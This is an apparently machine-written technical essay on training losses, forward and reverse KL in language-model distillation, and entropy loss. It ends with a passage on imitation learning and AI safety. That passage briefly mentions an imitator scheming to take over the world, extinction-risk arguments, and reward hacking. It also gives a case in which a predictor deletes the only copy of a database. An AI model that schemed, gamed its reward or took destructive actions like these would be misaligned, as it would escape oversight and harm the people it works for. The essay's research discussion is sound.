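If people write "floor", the model should be penalized less for putting probability on "couch" than on "moon". Word similarity replaces the missing data probabilities. This could help a model keep a rare synonym that the other methods would discard. But words can be similar because they appear in similar contexts, so "accept" and "decline" may also be close together, and the penalty for spreading probability across both would then be low.

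The bound has the same weakness as the $-q$ loss. Ren and colleagues point out that when several tokens are possible, the bound is lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the token with the smallest expected cost. In training, they scale the bound and log loss to the same size and average them, which restores some coverage.

They compared the methods by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on text generated by GPT-2 large, so that they could calculate the text's true probability. Lower perplexity means better coverage in the first column and more plausible samples in the second.

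| Loss | Perplexity of the source's text under the model | Perplexity of the model's text under the source |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 70.1 | 114.5 |
| TaiLr | 73.5 | 95.2 |
| MixCE | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| EMO | 74.9 | 55.9 |

EMO made the model's text much more plausible while increasing log loss by only 0.07 nats per token. The comparison may be unfair to TaiLr, because Ren and colleagues tried only values of $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9, far above the best values that Ji and colleagues reported.

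They also fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With EMO, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 47.5 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 44.9 with log loss. This is encouraging for accuracy, but a multiple-choice test cannot measure whether the model's writing covers the range of what people write.

### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested the $-q$ loss, the extreme case of TaiLr and MixCE, on larger models. It compared this loss with log loss in fine-tuning on 27 benchmarks, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics, it also tested a token-level form of loss truncation that ignores any token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2. The table shows average scores for mathematics and medicine, and the percentage of exactly correct answers to puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard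 characters.

| Task and model | Log loss | Log loss without unlikely tokens | $-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | not tested | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | not tested | 0 |

Before fine-tuning, the models gave the tokens in the mathematics examples an average probability of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. In a subject where a model already predicts well, a token with low probability is probably a distraction. In the puzzles, nearly every correct token had low probability, so the $-q$ loss gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Log loss also did better for languages with little training data. These results show the risk of using a model's own probabilities to identify noise, because valid text that is new to the model also gets low probability.

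The $-q$ loss is now in wider use. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls it "recently popularized" and uses it alongside log loss to train models on long reasoning texts. But every test on a large model starts from one already trained with log loss. An untrained model gives each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 a probability of about 0.00002, so the $-q$ loss would hardly change it at first. Li and colleagues suggest that such losses might help late in pretraining, when a model has learned enough to recognise some of the noise in web text. Zhang and colleagues see MixCE as hard to use in pretraining because the best $\eta$ varies with the data and trying several values would take too much compute.

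## Distillation with reverse KL

We can't measure a sentence's probability from a corpus that doesn't contain it, but we can compute one with another language model. Given "The ferry was late, so we played cards in the car", a teacher model computes a probability for every token, and the product of these is the sentence's probability under the teacher. If $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's, we can estimate reverse KL by sampling texts from the student and averaging $\log q - \log p$ over them.

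The student learns to match the teacher rather than human text. Reverse KL may keep the student from adding spread of its own, but it doesn't remove the teacher's existing spread. The student also inherits any narrowing of the teacher's output, whether from later training or from sharpening.

### Reverse KL as a reward

Differentiating reverse KL with respect to the student's parameters $\theta$ gives two sums over texts $y$:

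$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y \nabla_\theta q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\sum_y q(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log q(y).$$

The second sum equals $\sum_y\nabla_\theta q(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Replacing $\nabla_\theta q(y)$ in the first sum with $q(y)\nabla_\theta\log q(y)$ turns it into an average over the student's own texts:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\big(\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log q(y)\big].$$

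This is a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. The student generates a text $y$, which receives a reward of $\log p(y)-\log q(y)$, and the update makes texts with high rewards more probable. The first term favours text to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the second favours text that the student rarely generates, which discourages repeating a single good answer.

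Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) compare how the two divergences change each logit in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*. The forward-KL update raises the logit of token $j$ in proportion to $p_j-q_j$, and the reverse-KL update raises it in proportion to $q_j\big(\log(p_j/q_j)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)$. The table applies both formulas to the student that gives "mat", "floor" and "couch" probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, where the teacher gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

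| | mat | floor | couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, $\log p-\log q$ | −0.47 | 1.50 | −0.69 |
| Change in logit, reverse KL | −0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Change in logit, forward KL | −0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The updates have the same signs here, but the factor $q_j$ makes the reverse KL update much smaller when the student gives a token almost no probability. Suppose the teacher splits its probability equally between "mat" and "floor", while the student gives "floor" only 0.001. Forward KL raises the logit of "floor" by 0.499 in these units and reverse KL by 0.007, about 70 times less. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore take a very long time to recover such a token, even if it has the capacity to match the teacher.

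### The part of the gradient that most programs drop

The log ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Reverse KL between whole texts therefore equals the sum of the reverse KLs at each token, averaged over contexts that the student wrote. If $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions at position $t$, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_s\nabla_\theta\log q(y_s\mid y_{<s})\sum_{t>s}\mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

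The first part improves the student's predictions in the contexts it has reached. The second makes it less likely to choose tokens that lead to contexts where it predicts badly. Zucchet and Linderman point out that most implementations keep only the first part. These implementations treat the student's text as fixed and ignore how each token affects the quality of later predictions.

The two German translations of "Thank you" show the effect this omission can have. Suppose the teacher begins with "Danke" half the time and "Vielen" half the time, and writes the matching second word 99 per cent of the time. The student's choice of second word can't depend on which of the two came first. With the token-level loss, the student learns to begin with each word half the time, because that matches the teacher at the first position. It then has to give "schön" and "Dank" half the probability each,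 so half of its output mixes the two phrases. Its reverse KL is 1.61 nats. The full gradient would lead it to begin with one of the two words about 99 per cent of the time, for a reverse KL of 0.68 nats.

The earlier explanation of why a student trained with reverse KL settles on one German phrase therefore holds only if training uses whole texts and the full gradient. A token-level loss can still sharpen each prediction, but it doesn't penalize the student for choosing openings that it can't finish well.

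Developers drop the second part because it is hard to estimate. It multiplies the gradient for each token by the sum of all later divergences, which varies greatly between samples. Zucchet and Linderman also link the second part to reward hacking, in which a model produces texts that score well without being good.

Programs often make further approximations to save computation. Some estimate $\mathrm{KL}_t$ from only the token that the student sampled, and use that token's log ratio as its reward. Differentiating the log ratio directly wouldn't work, because the derivative averages to zero whatever probabilities the teacher gives.

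Other programs compare only the $k$ most probable tokens, which can change the student's entropy. In simulations by Zucchet and Linderman, the effect depended on whether these were the student's or the teacher's most probable tokens and on how the program handled the remaining probability. When the program used the student's tokens and grouped all others into one extra category, a smaller $k$ gave higher entropy. When it discarded the others and rescaled both distributions, $k$ made little difference early in training.

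### Which divergence, and whose text

Two papers that first circulated in 2023 introduced most of these ideas to language models. *MiniLLM*, by Gu, Dong and colleagues, trained the student on its own text, which is called on-policy training. It minimised reverse KL and, unusually, kept the part of the gradient that passes through sampling. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, introduced generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which can use several divergences and any mixture of the teacher's text and the student's.

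When a method compares the teacher and student over whole texts, the direction of the KL divergence also determines which model's texts the loss averages over. Forward KL averages over the teacher's texts, and reverse KL averages over the student's. With a token-level loss, a developer can choose the direction and the source of the texts separately.

| | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
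| Forward KL | Ordinary distillation | GKD with forward KL |
| Reverse KL | Luong and colleagues | MiniLLM |

Training on the student's own text can help even without reverse KL. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the effect of the text alone by running GKD with forward KL and varying the share of the training text that the student generated. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. On MATH500, a standard test of competition mathematics, the student solved an average of 64.5 per cent of the problems when it generated half of the text, 65.3 per cent when it generated four fifths, and 67.2 per cent when it generated all of it. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose from 5.8 to 6.7 and then 9.2 per cent.

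The reverse pairing has the same effect. Luong and colleagues trained every student on fixed text from a teacher and varied only the loss. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between a student's output and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it over five sets of instructions.

| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B to GPT-2 120M | 16.7 | 19.3 |
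| GPT-2 1.5B to GPT-2 340M | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| OPT 6.7B to OPT 1.3B | 20.9 | 21.1 |

The advantage of reverse KL shrinks from 2.7 points for the smallest student to 0.2 for the largest. Limited capacity would produce this pattern, but the largest student also comes from a different model family and has a different teacher. The students generated their answers at a temperature of 1, so any extra spread in probability lowered their scores.

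On-policy distillation is now common in post-training. Zucchet and Linderman cite the technical reports for Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, and list DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers used distillation to strengthen reasoning. A 2025 post by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab describes a simple recipe that uses the log ratio of each sampled token as its reward and ignores that token's effect on later ones. According to Jin and colleagues, that post and the Qwen3 report both show on-policy distillation matching reinforcement learning on mathematics using about a tenth of the compute. One likely reason is that the teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics often gives one reward for the whole answer.

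### Entropy after distillation from Qwen3

Zucchet and Linderman found that the choice of divergence changed the student's entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text did. They did twelve training runs, four with each of three Qwen3 teachers (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), and each run lasted 800 steps of 32 problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of which model was the teacher or which had written the text.

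A student's entropy can change simply because its answers create different contexts, so they also measured entropy on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The divergences had the same effects on this set, and training with reverse KL on the teacher's text lowered entropy the most. The teacher's size hardly mattered, probably because the Qwen developers had distilled all three teachers from the same larger models.

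Reverse KL slightly improved the student's accuracy at a sampling temperature of 1, while forward KL reduced it. But when Zucchet and Linderman sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, all twelve students solved more MATH500 problems than the base model (43.0 to 46.3 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent). Much of the accuracy lost with forward KL may therefore have been due to extra spread that a sampling rule can remove. Tuned nucleus sampling similarly removed most of MixCE's advantage.

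These runs are weak evidence about which method is most accurate, because the researchers didn't tune any of them for accuracy. They also can't test the entropy identity, because the training program stored numbers with too little precision to update the parameter that controls the overall scale of the logits.

### When reverse KL raises entropy

Reverse KL contains a term that favours spread as well as one that opposes it:

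$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}[-\log p(v)]-H(q).$$

The first term is small when the student chooses tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, and the second is small when the student's entropy is high. The first term dominates when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token. When the teacher gives similar probabilities to many tokens, the first term depends little on which of them the student chooses, and the second pushes the student towards a flatter distribution.

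In Zucchet and Linderman's single softmax layer, a student trained with reverse KL usually had lower entropy than its targets, but it had higher entropy when there were too many contexts or the targets were too uncertain. The model that couldn't distinguish between two invitations is a small example of the higher-entropy case. Its entropy under reverse KL was 1.02 nats, compared with 0.55 in the data.

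They also prove that when the targets are close to uniform, the two divergences reduce to the same squared error between the student's and teacher's logits, and so have the same solution. Their formula for the excess entropy, $(1-h/n)(\ln d-H(p))$, therefore applies to reverse KL as well.

Developers sometimes use a compromise between the two, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both models with the mixture $m=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$:

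$$\mathrm{JS}_\lambda=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

After rescaling, the divergence approaches forward KL as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and reverse KL as $\lambda$ goes to 1. Early in training, the layer's entropy fell smoothly as $\lambda$ increased. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at one value of $\lambda$, which was closer to 1 for harder tasks. A setting that gives moderate spread in a short run may therefore give quite a different amount in a long one.

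Reverse KL didn't raise average entropy in any of the Qwen3 runs. Zucchet and Linderman still expect it to raise entropy in some contexts, which the average wouldn't show.

### When the teacher is the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct answer to the same problem. This information makes the teacher more certain, and the student learns to be more certain without it. Since the teacher is a copy of the student, the next teacher starts with less entropy too. If each round removed 5 per cent of the remaining entropy, about 8 per cent of the original would be left after fifty rounds.

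Zucchet and Linderman tested this with Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed when they used reverse KL. It also collapsed with an even mixture of the two divergences if they copied the student into the teacher at every step. When the teacher was instead a slowly moving average of recent students, entropy stayed stable. When entropy didn't collapse, these choices changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

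A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, behaved the same way on school mathematics problems. In 500-step runs, only forward KL left the model with more entropy than it started with. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, reverse KL made the model less accurate than before training, whereas settings closer to forward KL still improved accuracy at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

Other researchers have also done self-distillation without reverse KL, though not always intentionally. Zucchet and Linderman found that one paper on the method reports using reverse KL, but its published code uses forward KL.

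### Remedies for lost diversity

Average entropy doesn't show where a student has become too certain. Jin and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter student they had distilled from it using reverse KL on the student's own text. On competition problems, the teacher's entropy was at least 1 nat at 18.5 per cent of tokens, compared with 6.8 per cent for the student. The two models had similar shares of tokens with entropy between about 0.1 and 1 nat. The student had mainly lost uncertainty where the teacher spread probability over several continuations.

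Their remedy adds forward KL on the tokens where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats, about 15 to 20 per cent of them. This term uses only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, so the student doesn't have to copy the unlikely ones. The change brought the student's distribution of entropies much closer to the teacher's.

They also tried rewarding the student for entropy in general. Average entropy was then about as high as with the added forward KL, but the student matched the teacher less closely at uncertain points. It solved 66.9 per cent of MATH500 problems, compared with 68.7 per cent with the forward KL, evidently because the extra randomness fell on the wrong tokens.

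Jin and colleagues blame reverse KL for unstable training when the teacher is uncertain, but their simulation is poor evidence for this. It has 80 tokens, and the student samples only from its ten most likely. The student's most likely token changed 84 times on average with an uncertain teacher and about 7 times with a confident one. But if the student has matched the teacher's relative probabilities on its ten tokens, the reward for each is the log of the teacher's total probability on all ten, which is negative. Every update then lowers the sampled token's logit, until another token takes its place. An uncertain teacher puts more probability outside the ten, so tokens are replaced more often. Subtracting the average reward would remove the effect.

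Luong and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for overconfidence. Let $m$ be the next token in the training text, and let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the two models' distributions over all other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Reverse KL then splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{q_m\log\frac{q_m}{p_m}+(1-q_m)\log\frac{1-q_m}{1-p_m}}_{\text{probability of the token }m}+\underbrace{(1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{all other tokens}}.$$

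The student can reduce the last term by improving its predictions for the other tokens or just by raising $q_m$. If $q_m$ already equals the teacher's 0.6 but the divergence over the other tokens is 0.5 nats, the last term still pushes the logit of $m$ up, with a gradient of $0.6\times0.4\times0.5=0.12$. This pressure never disappears if the student lacks the capacity to match the teacher on the other tokens.

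Their remedy replaces the factor $1-q_m$ in the last term with a constant, so that raising $q_m$ no longer reduces it. Average ROUGE-L rose from 19.3 to 20.8 for the smallest student and from 21.1 to 23.1 for OPT. Diversity improved much less. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.755 with forward KL and 0.60 with reverse KL, and the remedy raised the reverse KL figure only to 0.62, closing about a seventh of the gap. On another diversity measure, which compares a model's outputs with one another, forward and reverse KL hardly differed even without the remedy.

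Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, keep both terms of reverse KL but give them different weights. With a weight of $\lambda$ on matching the teacher and $1-\lambda$ on the student's entropy, the best unrestricted student is

$$q(v)\;\propto\;p(v)^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}.$$

Equal weights give the teacher's distribution. The method sets $\lambda=1-H(p)/\ln d$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size, so that the student imitates the teacher more strongly when the teacher's distribution has lower entropy.

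The method is meant to preserve uncertainty, but this formula sharpens the teacher's distribution at nearly every token. The exponent is below 1 only if the teacher's entropy exceeds half of $\ln d$. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that threshold is 5.4 nats, the entropy of a choice among more than 200 equally likely tokens. At an entropy of 1 nat, the exponent is 9.8, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.1. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the student's entropy generally comes closer to the teacher's. If so, the students must end up far from the formula's solution.

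They also compared their method with the one from Jin and colleagues on instruction following. The table gives average ROUGE-L.

| Teacher and student | Reverse KL | Forward KL added at uncertain tokens | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B to 120M | 18.1 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B to TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 24.0 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B to 0.6B | 28.4 | 26.3 | 29.6 |

Adding forward KL made the results worse for two of the three students, though it had helped in mathematics. The metric, ROUGE-L, may explain part of this difference. It measures similarity to one reference answer, so a student gets no credit for keeping other good ways to respond. ROUGE-L also favours a method that sharpens the teacher's distribution. We can't tell from these scores which student best preserves the teacher's variety.

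### The objection from flexible models

A language model can represent many peaks, unlike the single bell curve that textbooks fit to a two-peaked distribution to illustrate mode-seeking. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this difference makes the illustration misleading. If a model is flexible enough to match its target, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, which keeps every mode. Wu, Tao and colleagues make a similar argument about distillation. As Luong and colleagues summarise it, the two divergences lead to the same student after enough training and differ mainly in the early stages.

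Simulations support the argument where its assumptions hold. Luong and colleagues fitted a distribution directly to a teacher's. By the end of training, forward and reverse KL gave similar results with 1,000 tokens, but reverse KL still gave much better results with 50,000, even though both could eventually have matched the teacher.

But a student must match the teacher in every context, which is much harder than matching it in one. A softmax can represent any distribution over "accept", "decline" and "hope", but the student in the invitation example can't match the teacher if it can't distinguish two contexts. GX-Chen and colleagues' example doesn't include this limit because it has a single distribution whose probabilities can be adjusted freely. In Zucchet and Linderman's softmax layer, the two divergences led to almost the same entropy when there were few contexts, but not when there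 were too many.

The Qwen3 experiments are harder to interpret because the student, though smaller than its teachers, trained for only 800 steps at a low learning rate and was probably still far from any optimum. Its entropy could depend on the divergence because its capacity was limited or because training had hardly begun. Early in training, the gradients of the two divergences also differ more than a low average KL would suggest, because they are similar only when the student and teacher give similar probabilities to every token, including rare ones that contribute little to the average.

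The objection therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect reverse KL to drop modes. A flexible student can still give a mode too little probability for a long time, because the reverse-KL update for a token shrinks as the student's probability for that token falls. And if the student is too small to match the teacher, forward and reverse KL no longer share an optimum.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows a model

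GX-Chen and colleagues mainly want to explain why models lose diversity in reinforcement learning. The usual objective there is to earn a high reward $R(y)$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi$, typically the model before this training:

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

Maximising this is equivalent to minimising reverse KL from $q$ to the distribution

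$$G(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

A model that solved the problem perfectly would be equal to $G$, so its diversity depends on how diverse $G$ is. For any two answers,

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the terms on the right. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a common setting of $\beta=0.001$ makes the answer with the higher reward about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so an answer that was a hundred times rarer than the other remains a hundred times rarer.

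Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the formula for the optimum but not this last property. The update is no longer the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about mass covering doesn't apply.

This account doesn't explain lost diversity in ordinary distillation. The student there maximizes the expected reward $\log p(y)$ plus its own entropy with a weight of 1, so the optimum is the teacher's distribution with all its modes. If the student loses some modes, the cause must be limited capacity, unfinished training or noise in the updates. If the entropy had a weight of $\beta$ instead, the optimum would be proportional to $p(y)^{1/\beta}$, which for small $\beta$ is much sharper than the teacher's distribution.

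Their simplest experiment suggests that the optimum isn't the whole explanation in reinforcement learning either. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing "1" or "2". All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one answer, in most cases "1", which the original model already preferred. The optimum would have kept the original ratio between the two answers. If that ratio was moderate, training must have concentrated probability more than the optimum would, perhaps by amplifying chance differences between samples.

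Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that those answers are equally likely in $G$. With the new rewards, the model wrote "1" and "2" about equally often in many runs. In a test of creative answers with Qwen3-1.7B, they counted how many meaningfully different answers the model gave to each question.

| Method | Different answers | Reward from a separate judge |
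|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| Ordinary rewards (RLOO) | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| Changed rewards, reverse KL | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| Changed rewards, forward KL | 4.62 | 1.60 |

The standard errors for the number of answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL result stands out, and only slightly. Diversity measured by meaning fell after training with every method. On this harder task, the remedy improved quality more clearly than it restored variety.

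### What commitment costs

A student that concentrates its probability on one approach may give better single answers, but it gains less from repeated attempts. Suppose one student has a 30 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves the same 40 per cent of problems and no others. The second is more accurate on average, but with eight attempts per problem it still solves only 40 per cent, while the first solves $1-0.7^8$, or about 94 per cent, at least once.

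Jin and colleagues report both kinds of result for eight attempts at each problem. The table shows their averages over six mathematics tests. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem.

| Student | Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Forward KL, teacher's text | 18.5 | 34.7 |
| | GRPO | 20.2 | 36.7 |
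| | Reverse KL, student's text | 19.8 | 36.6 |
| | With forward KL at uncertain tokens | 20.9 | 37.9 |
| 1.7B | Forward KL, teacher's text | 28.5 | 47.2 |
| | GRPO | 30.4 | 48.4 |
| | Reverse KL, student's text | 30.2 | 48.3 |
| | With forward KL at uncertain tokens | 31.2 | 50.7 |
| 4B | Forward KL, teacher's text | 36.6 | 58.0 |
| | GRPO | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| | Reverse KL, student's text | 41.5 | 56.7 |
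| | With forward KL at uncertain tokens | 43.3 | 61.8 |

Training the largest student with reverse KL on its own text raised its average accuracy by about 5 points over ordinary distillation, but the student solved slightly fewer problems at least once. GRPO showed the same trade-off. The two smaller students improved on both measures, so committing to one approach doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model solves at least once. The tests are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the six-test average by more than half a point.

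Adding forward KL at uncertain tokens helped more with repeated attempts than with single ones for all three students, and most of all for the largest. On the AIME problems, its advantage over reverse KL alone grew as Jin and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 8 to 128. One would expect this if the added term preserved ways of solving a problem that reverse KL had made rare.

Lost coverage also limits later reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model produces. If a student solves a problem once in a million attempts, eight sampled answers will almost certainly all be wrong, and the student will learn nothing from that problem. In a related argument about pretraining, *The Coverage Principle* holds that repeated sampling and later training succeed when a model gives good answers enough probability, and that log loss alone can be a poor guide to whether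 it does.

Suppose a teacher uses two correct methods equally often, and distillation leaves the student using one of them a thousand times less than the other. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally does not push the student back toward an even split, because the optimum preserves the student's ratio between the two methods.

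## What the spread means when a predictor imitates people

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a model that predicts what a particular person would do in a situation and then does it. Paul Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, calls such a system a "copycat". Its main attraction is that it would never do anything the person wouldn't do. For example, it wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless the person would do so in the same situation. A perfect predictor would have this property, though it would also reproduce the person's mistakes and vices.

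*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* sets out the concern that a competent imitator must learn something like human planning and may learn a slightly different version of it. Christiano's objection to the copycat is simpler. He expects most realistic systems to be unable to copy a person exactly in any rich domain, so their behaviour will depend on how they approximate that person. He also suggests that the person could get help from other AI systems while giving demonstrations. That would make the imitator more useful but the demonstrations harder to copy.

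### A robot that can copy only the failures

Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95 per cent of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. We would like the robot to stack them slowly, but by several natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time, because the person sometimes fails and never stacks the blocks slowly.

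Christiano says that constant failure also minimises the KL divergence. This is true of reverse KL, which is 3.0 nats (ln 20) for a robot that always fails and infinite for one that ever stacks the blocks slowly. Forward KL is infinite for both, because neither robot ever stacks the blocks quickly. To compare them under forward KL, we can assume that the robot stacks the blocks quickly once in a thousand attempts, however we train it.

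| Robot | Quick stack | Slow stack | Collapse | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise always fails | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 6.36 | 2.98 |
| Usually stacks slowly | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 6.48 | infinite |

Forward KL is lower for the robot that also fails, but only by 0.12 nats. It barely penalises slow stacking, whereas reverse KL rules it out. Neither divergence rewards slow stacking, because neither depends on what the person was trying to do.

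The same thing could happen with text. Suppose people work out multiplications on scratch paper and include only the results in what they publish. A model that can't multiply in one step might get the right answer by writing out the working, but its training text never includes any. Training with log loss then leads it to spread its probability over plausible numbers.

A loss that counted slow stacking as close to quick stacking would avoid the problem, and the earth mover's distance can do this. But someone has to decide which behaviours are similar, which may be easy for stacking blocks but is much harder for written answers.

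Christiano's case is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often real imitators face such a choice. He thinks falling back on maximisation is sensible, for example by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour and training the robot to score highly. But he wants to avoid some of maximisation's problems, so he also looks for ways to repair imitation.

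### Demonstrations that are easier to copy

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations. A person, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, both attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced each result. Arthur learns to make Eva mistake him for Hugh. Hugh tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down until he took ten seconds, which would give Arthur a success he could copy.

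Without Hugh's efforts, this would be a generative adversarial network. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also compares it to a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, in which a learner keeps searching for behaviour that a classifier will attribute to the expert. Christiano adds cooperation from the expert. If Hugh succeeds, his behaviour becomes something Arthur can represent, and Arthur's limited capacity no longer causes an error.

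The method can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two sets of abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. More exactly, the training fails if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one with no method Hugh can learn and one with no method Arthur can learn.

Christiano acknowledges several other difficulties. Experience with adversarial networks suggests that Eva and Arthur need to be about equally capable. Hugh has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them, so Eva must be transparent, explain her guesses or give detailed feedback. The procedure takes a lot of human work, so in practice Hugh would step in only on decisions chosen at random or flagged as possible errors. Developers would then need a way to build up from the intersection to Arthur's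 full abilities, and Christiano is unsure how often that would work. The proposal has not been tested experimentally.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, tested imperfect imitation in small control tasks. They show that several standard ways of training a robot from demonstrations amount to minimising different divergences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, also presents imitation as divergence minimisation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, maximises the average log probability of the expert's actions, which is the same as minimising log loss with actions in place of tokens.

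Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right. A robot that draws its steering angle from one bell curve of fixed width will centre the curve on the tree, for the same reason that a single Gaussian peaks between two clusters of data. Ke and colleagues argue that copying either route is enough in many such tasks, so they prefer reverse KL, under which an imperfect robot would always turn the same way. They consider this a safe and predictable way to fail because the demonstrators have already driven that route.

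In the simplest experiment by Ke and colleagues, there are three actions, and the expert chooses *a* and *b* equally often but never *c*. The learner can always choose *a*, always choose *b*, or choose each of them with a small probability $\epsilon$ and *c* the rest of the time. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, this mixed policy picks *c* 90 per cent of the time, yet its forward KL is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, whereas always choosing *a* has an infinite forward KL. Using exact divergences, they found that minimizing forward KL led to the mixed policy and minimizing reverse KL to a pure one, except when $\epsilon$ was large. The result depends on leaving out a policy that splits its choices evenly between *a* and *b*, which a softmax could easily represent.

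They also used a grid of nine squares, where the expert takes more than one route around an undesirable square in the centre. When they compared every available policy, the one with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while those with the lowest forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence fell between the routes. Policies trained by gradient descent behaved the same way.

Their largest experiments, on six simulated robots, don't test the obstacle argument, because the demonstrations came from trained programs that each had only one way of doing the task. Reverse KL earned a higher reward than the Jensen–Shannon method on three robots and about the same on the other three, but both methods also used part of the true reward during training.

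Ke and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL is hard to estimate, because the ratio that a classifier must learn has no upper limit and learning it may take exponentially many samples. The problem is easier if the learner can query the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, much as a student model in distillation can query its teacher. They also suggest keeping the ordinary loss and adding a penalty for anything the expert is known to avoid, such as hitting obstacles.

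A language model can't output a token halfway between two others, but it can still combine two safe plans into a harmful one. Suppose half of all administrators copy a database to a new server and then delete the original, and the other half leave it where it is. A predictor that fails to track whether it has made the copy may delete the only version. The experiments with grids and simple choices don't show how often language models make this kind of mistake.

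### One harmful answer in a million

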